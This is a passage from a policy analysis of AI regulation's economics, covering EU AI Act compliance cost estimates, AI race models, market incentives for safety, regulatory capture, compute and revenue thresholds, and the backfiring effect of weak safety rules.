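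CEPS also corrected the figure of €400,000 for a small company's high-risk product. Mueller seems to have added €330,000, the top estimate for setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product), to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. The low estimate for setup was €193,000. A company that already has such a system pays much less, and it can use the same system for its next product.

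The Commission left this cost out of its impact assessment. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that the Commission did so because it reasoned that most companies making AI systems already have quality systems. That may be true of a medical device maker, but it is doubtful for a new company. The official figure is therefore least reliable for the firms that the displacement argument is about.

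The same issue affects the benefits. When the Commission said that companies would already be doing much of the required work, Mueller told Tech Monitor that "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. Both points have some merit. The law costs little and changes little if firms already test their systems well, but it costs more and may prevent more harm if they don't. An estimate makes the law look better than it is if it assumes good existing practice when counting costs but bad practice when counting benefits.

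Later estimates for a single high-risk system are at least as high as the ones CEPS disputed. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost at roughly $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *The Batch*. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry argument in The Parliament Magazine for delaying the rules, gives €320,000 to €600,000 upfront and up to €150,000 a year for a company with 50 workers. The statistical office has no obvious stake in the result, so its figure makes the industry range more credible.

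### General-purpose models and audits

For developers of general-purpose models, the most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The organization favored stricter rules, and it used a draft of the Act that was tougher on these developers than the alternatives then under negotiation. It made several assumptions:

- For in-house evaluation, five extra staff work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the work by a third.
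- The price of outside evaluation resembles that of product checks in industries such as cars and medical devices.
- Documentation and a quality system cost €360,000 for a model of any size.

| Training compute | In-house evaluation | Outside evaluation | Total with documentation | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
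| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are too low for many developers, because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips as an investment in one model. Developers can reuse chips or rent them instead of buying. The European Commission estimates that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, compared with The Future Society's €234 million. If training cost €30 million, the same €0.98 million would be 3.3% of that, about eight times the published share. Even that share is unlikely to decide whether a company trains a model.

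The estimate also leaves out much of what developers now have to do, such as protecting their models from theft and reporting incidents. It is therefore a better guide to testing costs than to a large developer's total burden in late 2026. State legislatures' fiscal analyses don't provide the missing figures, since they mainly estimate what a bill will cost the government.

Outside audits are especially hard to price because they vary widely in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends that the leading companies move soon to the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organization. Such an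 audit would probably cost far more than the €410,000 that The Future Society allowed for evaluating one large model. An Illinois audit could cost more or less, depending on how closely the auditors look.

### A frontier lab and a 30-person firm

A rough comparison shows how differently these costs affect large and small companies. The large lab has an assumed training budget of €1 billion a year. That is half of what The Future Society estimated for building one model at 10^26 FLOP, chips included. Its assumed compliance bill is deliberately high:

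- 20 full-time staff at €400,000 each: €8 million
- outside audits: €2 million
- lawyers and other expenses: €2 million

The total is €12 million, more than eight times The Future Society's figure for its largest model.

The small firm has 30 people and a budget of €6 million, assuming each person costs €200,000 including office and computing costs. If it sells a high-risk product in the EU, its set-up cost ranges from CEPS's top figure of €330,000 to the industry figure of €600,000. In later years it pays between €71,400 (CEPS) and €150,000 (industry).

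| Developer | Yearly budget | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | €1 billion for training (assumed) | €12 million (assumed) | 1.2% |
| Smaller lab with a model at 10^26 FLOP | €80 million (assumed) | €1.41 million | 1.8% |
| 30-person firm with a high-risk product, first year | €6 million (assumed) | €330,000 to €600,000 | 5.5% to 10% |
| The same firm, later years | €6 million (assumed) | €71,400 to €150,000 | 1.2% to 2.5% |
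| 30-person firm with no covered product | €6 million (assumed) | €20,000 for legal advice (assumed) | 0.3% |

After the first year, the small firm's burden is about the same as the frontier lab's, or twice as large. The burden is much heavier in the first year. At the top estimate, compliance costs as much as three of the firm's 30 employees, and the firm has to pay before it knows whether anyone will buy the product. As with apps, a cost that comes before launch deters products that would have succeeded as well as those that would have failed.

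Compliance would have to cost the frontier lab €100 million, or 250 staff at the assumed salary, to take up a tenth of its training budget. Disclosure rules are unlikely to cost that much, but rules that force a company to redesign its products might. ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and combine users' data. That is a year's work for 355 engineers, or €142 million at €400,000 each. ITIF describes these hours as paperwork, but the DMA also requires companies to change their products.

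Delay could cost a large lab more than staff and auditors do. If a new model would bring in €500 million a year, launching it a month late costs about €42 million in revenue, more than three times the assumed compliance bill. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs because only rich companies can afford frontier training. The figures here support that claim for reports and audits. But the paper also proposes official approval before training or release, and the cost of that would depend on how long approval took.

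### Start-ups and delayed launches

We have less good evidence on how AI rules have affected start-ups than on what the rules might cost, and much of it comes from organizations that want lighter rules. The KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, quotes a mid-sized company that spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" on compliance without improving its product. The association also complains that the boundaries between the AI Act and industry-specific laws are unclear, so it objects to the accumulation of rules as well as their cost. Such accounts are useful for identifying possible problems but not for estimating how common they are, because an association has an incentive to pick its worst cases.

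The best-known product delays had causes other than the AI Act, or several causes at once. ITIF says that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act. European customers got the product later, but there is no sign that Microsoft moved the work to a less scrutinized place.

*Study Finds Europe's Digital Regulation Targeting the U.S. Didn't Help Europe* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, also covers the DMA. It examined 2,276 European start-ups with venture funding from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 70% ended in a sale to another company, 6% listed on a stock exchange and 24% shut down. Without a comparison, these percentages don't show whether regulation changed the outcome. The Parliament Magazine's figure that Europe makes only 7.5% of the world's AI investment has the same weakness. The small share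 could be due to the AI Act or to the shallow capital markets that Bradford blames.

Any such data can show only a limited amount, because the high-risk duties were never due before August 2026 and the Commission wants to postpone them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports delays in naming national authorities and in publishing the technical standards that companies need to comply. Start-ups may already be avoiding high-risk products in anticipation, as app developers seem to have done before GDPR. But venture investors reacted to GDPR much more after it took effect than after it was adopted two years earlier, so funding data from before the high-risk duties begin could understate their eventual effect.

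If fewer AI companies were founded in the United States, the cause would more likely be interest rates, chip prices or competition with the big labs than SB 53, which exempts nearly all new companies from its main duties.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that accumulated rules have sometimes hurt competitiveness, and the Commission has begun a "Digital Fitness Check" to study the joint effect of its digital laws. Eunews (2025) reports an official estimate that simpler AI Act documentation for small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies would save at least €225 million a year. That estimate covers only paperwork savings and does not measure how many firms would otherwise close, move or never start.

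Economists will be able to run a better test once the high-risk duties apply. They could compare funding for European start-ups that build hiring or credit-scoring tools with funding for those that build products the duties don't cover, such as games, and make the same comparison in the United States as a check. To estimate m as well, they would have to follow the founders and customers who left and find out what they built or used instead.

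## Whether fewer, larger AI labs mean less risk

Some founders who give up because of compliance costs will join a large lab, and some of their customers will buy from one, so AI development will become more concentrated. This could make AI safer, because in most economic models of AI races, competitors take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. Critics of regulation usually count the concentration as a harm.

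### Why a few labs lead

Regulation did not cause most of today's concentration in AI. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, attributes established companies' advantage to how the supply chain is organized, the cost of development and the industry's belief that bigger is better. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* dates that belief to around 2012, when it became clear that models improved a lot with more data and computing power. The big technology companies had most of both, and they could pay the people who knew how to use them.

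The leading labs also pulled ahead before the current laws applied. According to Built In's *How Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' May Harm AI Development in the US*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each had revenue well over $1 billion in 2024, and no other company passed $100 million. These figures are rough and presumably refer to AI products only. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 took effect later, so neither created the gap, although either could make it harder to close.

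Compliance is also cheap compared with the other costs of competing at the frontier. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP costs about €2 billion, according to The Future Society's figures, so a company that can raise only €50 million could not build one even if compliance were free. Rules probably affect concentration more among smaller firms, as GDPR did among advertising vendors.

The labs may not keep their lead. CSET expects the industry to become less competitive, but Lawfare points out that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep users on a dominant platform.

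### How a race makes labs less careful

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
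3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
4. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and then one team lowers its level slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). With more rivals, each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety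 level. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
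| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they mean less when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. This exception is narrow because, at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if the risk with two is already about 5% or less. Extra teams make no difference if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill matters enough for every team to choose total safety.

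Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk can increase when teams can see each other's capability. When μ is 5, the risk with two teams rises from 3% to 9.7%, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to take risks. This might count against laws that make labs disclose what their models can do, though labs already advertise much of it.

The model assumes that the first AI decides everything and that precautions only slow a team down. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Lawfare disputes that AI competition is a race, because it has no finish line and a lab that moves ahead often speeds up the rivals who copy it. Labs have less reason to skip precautions if they lose little by coming second, which corresponds to a low e in the model.

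In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. The size of the gap between labs may therefore matter as well as the number of labs, although a short game is weak evidence of how a company's board would act.

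### When regulating a race helps

The-Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and colleagues proposed a different kind of model in *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, firms copy whichever strategy has been earning more, so successful strategies spread as in biological evolution. A safe firm pays for precautions and develops at speed 1, while an unsafe firm skips them and develops at a higher speed, s, but risks a setback that destroys its gains.

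The payoffs in a later version, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, show when the firms' interests conflict. Suppose unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, the risk of a setback is 50%, and the prize is worth 100 per unit of time to a firm that wins it safely. Leaving aside the small cost of precautions:

- Two safe firms win equally often and get 50 each.
- Two unsafe firms get 37.5 each (1.5 × 0.5 × 50).
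- An unsafe firm that competes with a safe one gets 75 (1.5 × 0.5 × 100), and the safe firm gets nothing.

Each firm does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a rule that makes both take precautions helps both.

At other levels of risk, the same rule is harmful or unnecessary. With unsafe firms 1.5 times as fast, the payoffs imply three ranges:

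| Risk of a setback | What firms do without regulation | Effect of forcing them to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Most are unsafe | Harmful: the delay costs them more than the setbacks would |
| 33% to 78% | Most are unsafe | Helpful: they would earn more if all were safe |
| Above 78% | Most learn to be safe | Unnecessary |

The boundaries are at 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). They reflect only the firms' own payoffs, and in the original model a setback hurts only the firm that took the risk. If an AI disaster also harmed the public, regulation would be worthwhile at risks far below 33%.

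Bova and colleagues then add to their model private regulators that AI companies must hire. If the government pays these regulators only for catching violations, good ones lose income because companies that expect to be caught behave safely. Paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have found works better. Illinois's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result prevents the problem of paying only for violations caught, but does not in itself reward a thorough audit.

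### How much the number of labs matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between frontier labs numerically. In the model, each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of leading the market, but it considers only part of the danger it adds, because it ignores the losses its rivals would suffer in a catastrophe.

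| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 81% |
| Three labs race | 75% |
| One of three labs slows to the pace of a common rule | 57% |
| Three labs race, but spend 25% of computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| Two labs race | 53% |
| A common rule slows all three labs | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would put half their computing power into capability research. In a version that starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%.

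In this model, going from three labs to two reduces the risk about as much as making all three devote five times as much of their computing power to safety. Both do far less than the common rule, which nearly stops capability research and lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. Having fewer labs is therefore a poor substitute for a rule on speed. The White House Accord contains no such rule, so it doesn't slow the race in the model, although its audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work.

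The result for extra labs depends partly on assuming that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The race ends if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, because no lab can get ahead. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read the rest.

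Other recent models also give only qualified support to concentration. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, and that mergers improve welfare in some circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that just two firms can keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe firms that delay their own products to learn from rivals' experiments.

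In all the race models, the competitors are labs that could plausibly come first. A 30-person company that adapts someone else's AI model is not one of them, so driving it out of business would not reduce the number of competitors. Rules would have to remove a frontier lab to produce the safety benefit these models describe, and disclosure duties that cost a small fraction of what such a lab spends on training are unlikely to do that.

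### When customers pay for safety

Race models leave out customers, who may prefer safer products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates fees with the firms, which add their own safety training and compete for customers. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

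Competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from rivals, so each firm gains more from safety than the industry does. In the model, when five firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each firm's incentive to invest in safety is 2.3 times the level that would maximize the industry's profit.

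But adding firms doesn't always make products safer. In the same example, each firm's incentive to invest is about a third lower with five firms than with two, because each sells less. But the provider has a stronger reason to invest when it has more customers, since each pays for a better model. Total safety investment can therefore fall at first as firms join the market and rise later. The provider may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

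In this model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI. Tsoy assumes regulators enforce the standard perfectly.

These results conflict with the race models less than they seem to. Tsoy's model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether three frontier labs are safer than five. It also excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can punish a firm for bad booking advice, but no refund or lost sale would make up for an AI-assisted pandemic.

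Customers also have to know which products are safe. The Civitas Institute, a think tank that favors competition between frontier labs, lists this as its first condition for a working market and notes that laws such as SB 53 aim to help by requiring disclosure. To that extent, disclosure rules and competition support each other.

### Single points of failure

CSET warns of a "digital monoculture" if too few companies supply the country's AI. Suppose each lab's model has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If one lab serves everyone, there is a 10% chance that a fault affects all users at once. If five labs each serve a fifth of users and their faults are independent, the average number of users affected is the same, but the chance that all are affected is 1 in 100,000. When only some labs' models fail, hospitals that use them could send patients to neighbors whose systems still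 work.

The calculation reverses when a single lab could cause a disaster for everyone. If each lab independently has a 2% chance of losing control of a model that could cause one, having five labs instead of one raises the total risk from 2% to 9.6%. Fewer labs may therefore be better when a single failure is catastrophic, even though having more suppliers protects against outages and common errors.

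Neither figure holds if the labs' failures are related. Labs that train on similar data and use similar safeguards may share the same weaknesses, and Choi and colleagues found that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technology becomes more alike. Small firms add little diversity if they all build on the same large model, so losing one of them would matter less than losing an independent developer that trains its own models.

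### Do large labs want rules that keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that large US labs are warning of danger at the same time that cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their commercial advantage. The Civitas Institute argues that regulation which shields established companies stifles innovation, as market consolidation does. Research on other industries found that heavy lobbying went with slower growth among small firms, which makes the charge of capture plausible.

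The companies' record on specific proposals is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the moratorium's critics.

| Proposal | For | Against | Whom it exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
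| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Meta, Google | Developers spending under $100 million on a training run |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, dropped in 2025 | Altman | Amodei | All AI developers, from state AI laws |
| California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Models under 10^26 operations; from the main duties, companies under $500 million in revenue |
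| Monitoring during training and testing, proposed for SB 53 in 2026 | OpenAI | Not known | Depends on the final text |

OpenAI fought two bills that exempted nearly every start-up, and it seems to have been trying to avoid costs of its own. Large labs that wanted these laws to keep start-ups out would likely have supported them together and asked for lower thresholds. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to interpret. The company already published a safety framework, so it had to spend less to comply than a competitor without one would, but a company sincerely worried about AI would also have supported the law.

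The thresholds do not rule out regulatory capture, because large labs can also use rules against one another. OpenAI made its 2026 proposal after expanding its own monitoring, and a competitor with weaker monitoring would have to do more to comply. The EU's systemic-risk duties also have no revenue exemption.

Critics also make the opposite charge. Built In argued that the moratorium would entrench large companies, because smaller firms need fair standards to compete. Large labs could benefit both from rules and from their absence, so the accusation alone is little help in judging a particular bill. It is more useful to ask who would have to do more work under the bill and whether that work would reduce risk. A monitoring requirement that might have caught the attack on Hugging Face earlier could be worthwhile even if it also hurts OpenAI's rivals.

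### The slowdown debate and smaller firms

The charge of self-interest returned in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman agreed on the need to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had already signed a petition for a slowdown, and described the enormous economic and geopolitical stakes as obstacles to one.

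*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. Whether it would depends on which companies the slowdown covers. Suppose a leading lab is at 100 on some scale of capability, a smaller one is at 70, and both gain 30 points a year. A rule that limits both to 10 points a year keeps the smaller lab 30 points behind. If the limit applies only above 90, the smaller lab reaches 90 in eight months, when the leader is at about 107, so the gap narrows to about 17 points.

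The second rule is better for competition, but it brings another lab close to the frontier. In most race models, that increases the danger unless the limit also applies to the newcomer once it arrives. A capability threshold would cover the newcomer automatically, whereas a revenue threshold might exempt a small lab with a very capable model.

A slowdown could also affect small firms that don't plan to train frontier models. In Gan's model, labs that do less research use the spare computing power to serve customers. That could make AI services cheaper, which would help firms that build on the labs' models but hurt those that sell competing ones.

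Labs that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from restricting output together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful joint safety work, and quotes Anthropic's request for clearer guidance. Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Smaller firms would still need a say in where the limits are set, because a private agreement among the leading labs could favor those labs even if it never mentioned prices.

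## Shifts to smaller models, application builders and internal use

A rule that applies only above some level of revenue, capability or computing power gives developers a reason to stay below that level. AI work can therefore move out of regulators' sight without anyone leaving the country. A developer might train a smaller model, leave safety work to the companies that build applications on its model, or keep its best model for its own staff.

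### The incentive to stay below a threshold

Compliance costs jump at a threshold, although the risk does not. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and owes an extra $3 million a year in compliance costs once its revenue passes $500 million. At $520 million, it earns $2 million more profit before paying the extra $3 million, so it would have made more money by staying at $500 million. At $530 million, the added profit equals the added cost. Only companies between $500 million and $530 million have a reason to limit their growth, and a company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about a month.

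A compute threshold is easier to stay under because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut the run by a tenth and avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties, probably with only a slightly weaker model. By The Future Society's figures, evaluating a model of this size costs about €0.6 million, so the developer would save little but also give up little. A lab that wants to build the world's most capable model cannot stay under the threshold, so the incentive mostly affects mid-sized developers.

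Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that companies may have an incentive to game compute thresholds, because "training compute" is hard to define. For example, developers often have to restart a failed run from an earlier point, and a law has to settle whether the discarded computation counts. If two states answered differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other. Regulators who suspected gaming might then start inspecting training practices, which would add to the labs' burden without making their models safer.

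Ball and Ramakrishnan give no example of a developer that has shrunk a model to avoid a rule, and outsiders would struggle to detect such a case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the thresholds in the EU Act and in a since-revoked US executive order rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. If developers published accurate figures, a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP and a gap just above it would be good evidence of avoidance. A single model below the threshold is weak evidence, since developers may also choose smaller models because they cost less to run.

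*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites research on a related problem with an earlier AI rule in New York. Companies decided for themselves whether the rule covered them, and many published nothing, so outsiders could not tell whether those companies were exempt or breaking the law.

### Why a fixed threshold misses more over time

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so capable models can fall below a fixed threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and this requirement halves every year. In a year, a model with that ability will need only 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. A year later, a new model with the same ability will need half that, and the law won't cover it.

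This had begun to happen by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many leading models of the day at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Models of this kind also do better when they get more computing power to work on each answer, but Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the existing thresholds count only the computing power used in training.

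Neither model is an example of displacement, because OpenAI released both before SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. An efficient small model counts toward the displaced share, d, only if a rule led the developer to build it instead of a larger one. Repealing rules would not bring small models built for other reasons back under scrutiny.

Meanwhile, the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. A fixed threshold meant for a handful of frontier models may therefore cover many ordinary ones a few years later, which would burden companies far from the frontier and spread regulators' attention thinly. The same threshold can also be too high for other models.

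Legislators can let an agency update the definitions that determine what a law covers. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on an early version of the California report, acknowledges fears that agencies would extend their powers too far or lack the knowledge to update definitions well. It recommends regular reviews, set procedures and fixed timelines. Under SB 53, California's cautious version of this approach, the reviewing agency can only recommend changes, so updates may be slow.

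Lowering a compute threshold need not burden small developers much. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP but kept its revenue test for the heavier duties, a start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to provide a short transparency report and incident reports. It would still not need a safety framework.

### Compute, revenue and company-wide thresholds

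Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its duties could then apply to any risky part of the company's work, including how it protects research secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. A company's spending also changes less abruptly than the design of its models, so legislators would not have to revise the threshold as often.

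Four invented developers show how the choice of threshold matters:

| Developer | Newest model above 10^26 FLOP? | Revenue above $500 million? | AI spending above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lab: no revenue, $1.5 billion in AI spending, model at 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large lab: $20 billion in revenue, $30 billion in AI spending, newest model at 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bank: $50 billion in revenue, $100 million in AI spending, model at 10^24 | No | Yes | No |
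| Efficient lab: $100 million in revenue, $200 million in AI spending, very capable model at 5 × 10^25 | No | No | No |

A spending threshold handles the first three cases best. It covers the large lab's small model and the new lab, which a revenue test would treat as a small business, but leaves out the bank. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so they exclude the new lab as well as the bank. Accepting high AI spending as an alternative to high revenue would bring in the new lab without affecting ordinary start-ups.

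Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting their costs among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat such entities as one company, and that there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. SB 53 already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

Labs that build capable models with few resources are a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size because small organizations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by headcount. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may fail if developers well behind the frontier can build models with dangerous abilities. They have no good answer for regulating those developers, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure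 from AI misuse.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. A revenue threshold makes sense for protecting start-ups, and a threshold based on the number of users makes sense for finding models on which much of the economy depends. Test results are the most direct way to find models that could help with cyberattacks. But developers get test results only after training and learn the number of users only after release, and experts may not agree on which tests to trust. Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. Bommasani and colleagues therefore see it as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

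The EU Act comes closest to this design. Its compute threshold creates a presumption, but the European Commission can also consider a model's test results, size and reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models below the threshold. These provisions could cover the efficient lab, though the criteria based on users would apply only after release.

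### When a rule on application builders backfires

A large developer can also respond to regulation by doing less safety work and leaving more of it to the companies that adapt its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a safety rule could cause this. In the game, a general developer builds a model with safety level b0. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the model and raises its safety level to b1. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

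If the general developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, the general developer earns b1 − b0² and the specialist earns b1 − (b1 − b0)².

1. With no rules, the specialist gains by adding safety until it has added 0.5, after which more would cost it more than it brings in. So b1 = b0 + 0.5.
2. The general developer expects this, so it chooses b0 to maximize b0 + 0.5 − b0². The best choice is 0.5. Final safety is 1 and each firm earns 0.75.
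3. A regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.9. If the general developer does nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.9 itself. It earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than quitting and earning nothing.
4. The general developer earns 0.9 if it does nothing, compared with 0.75 before. It therefore chooses b0 = 0, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.9.
5. The regulator then adds a minimum of 0.5 for the general developer. The specialist again adds 0.5, and final safety returns to 1.

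The same formulas give the results for other minimum levels:

| Minimum for specialist | Minimum for general developer | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | None | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

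In this case, a rule for the specialist alone backfires only if the minimum is between 0.75 and 1. Below that range, the general developer earns more by continuing to invest. Above it, the rule requires more safety than the firms would have provided without it, so safety rises. But the specialist then makes no profit, so a real specialist with any other costs might give up.

Stricter rules for both firms leave both better off than no rules, because the two minimums make the specialist's promise to invest more binding. Without rules, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma like that of the racing firms, since the specialist does better by breaking any such promise.

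Adding a minimum for the general developer to the specialist's existing one restores the lost safety and raises the specialist's earnings from 0.09 to 0.75, because the general developer takes back its share of the work. This weakens the argument that each added rule increases the burden. Repealing a rule can also reduce safety, which would fall to 0.9 again if a government dropped the general developer's minimum and kept the specialist's.

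### How much weight the model can bear

The result shows that backfiring is possible but not how often it happens. The worked case leaves out performance, but Laufer and colleagues also study a fuller game in which the firms choose how much to invest in both performance and safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) published a version of the paper under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They prove there that, with costs of the same general form, some weak rule for specialists will backfire in this fuller game whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. But the range of rules that backfire can be narrow. In a set of 49,686 simulated games, backfiring was limited to a few combinations of rules and reduced safety only modestly, while a wider range of rules benefited both firms. In an example from the 2025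 version, safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

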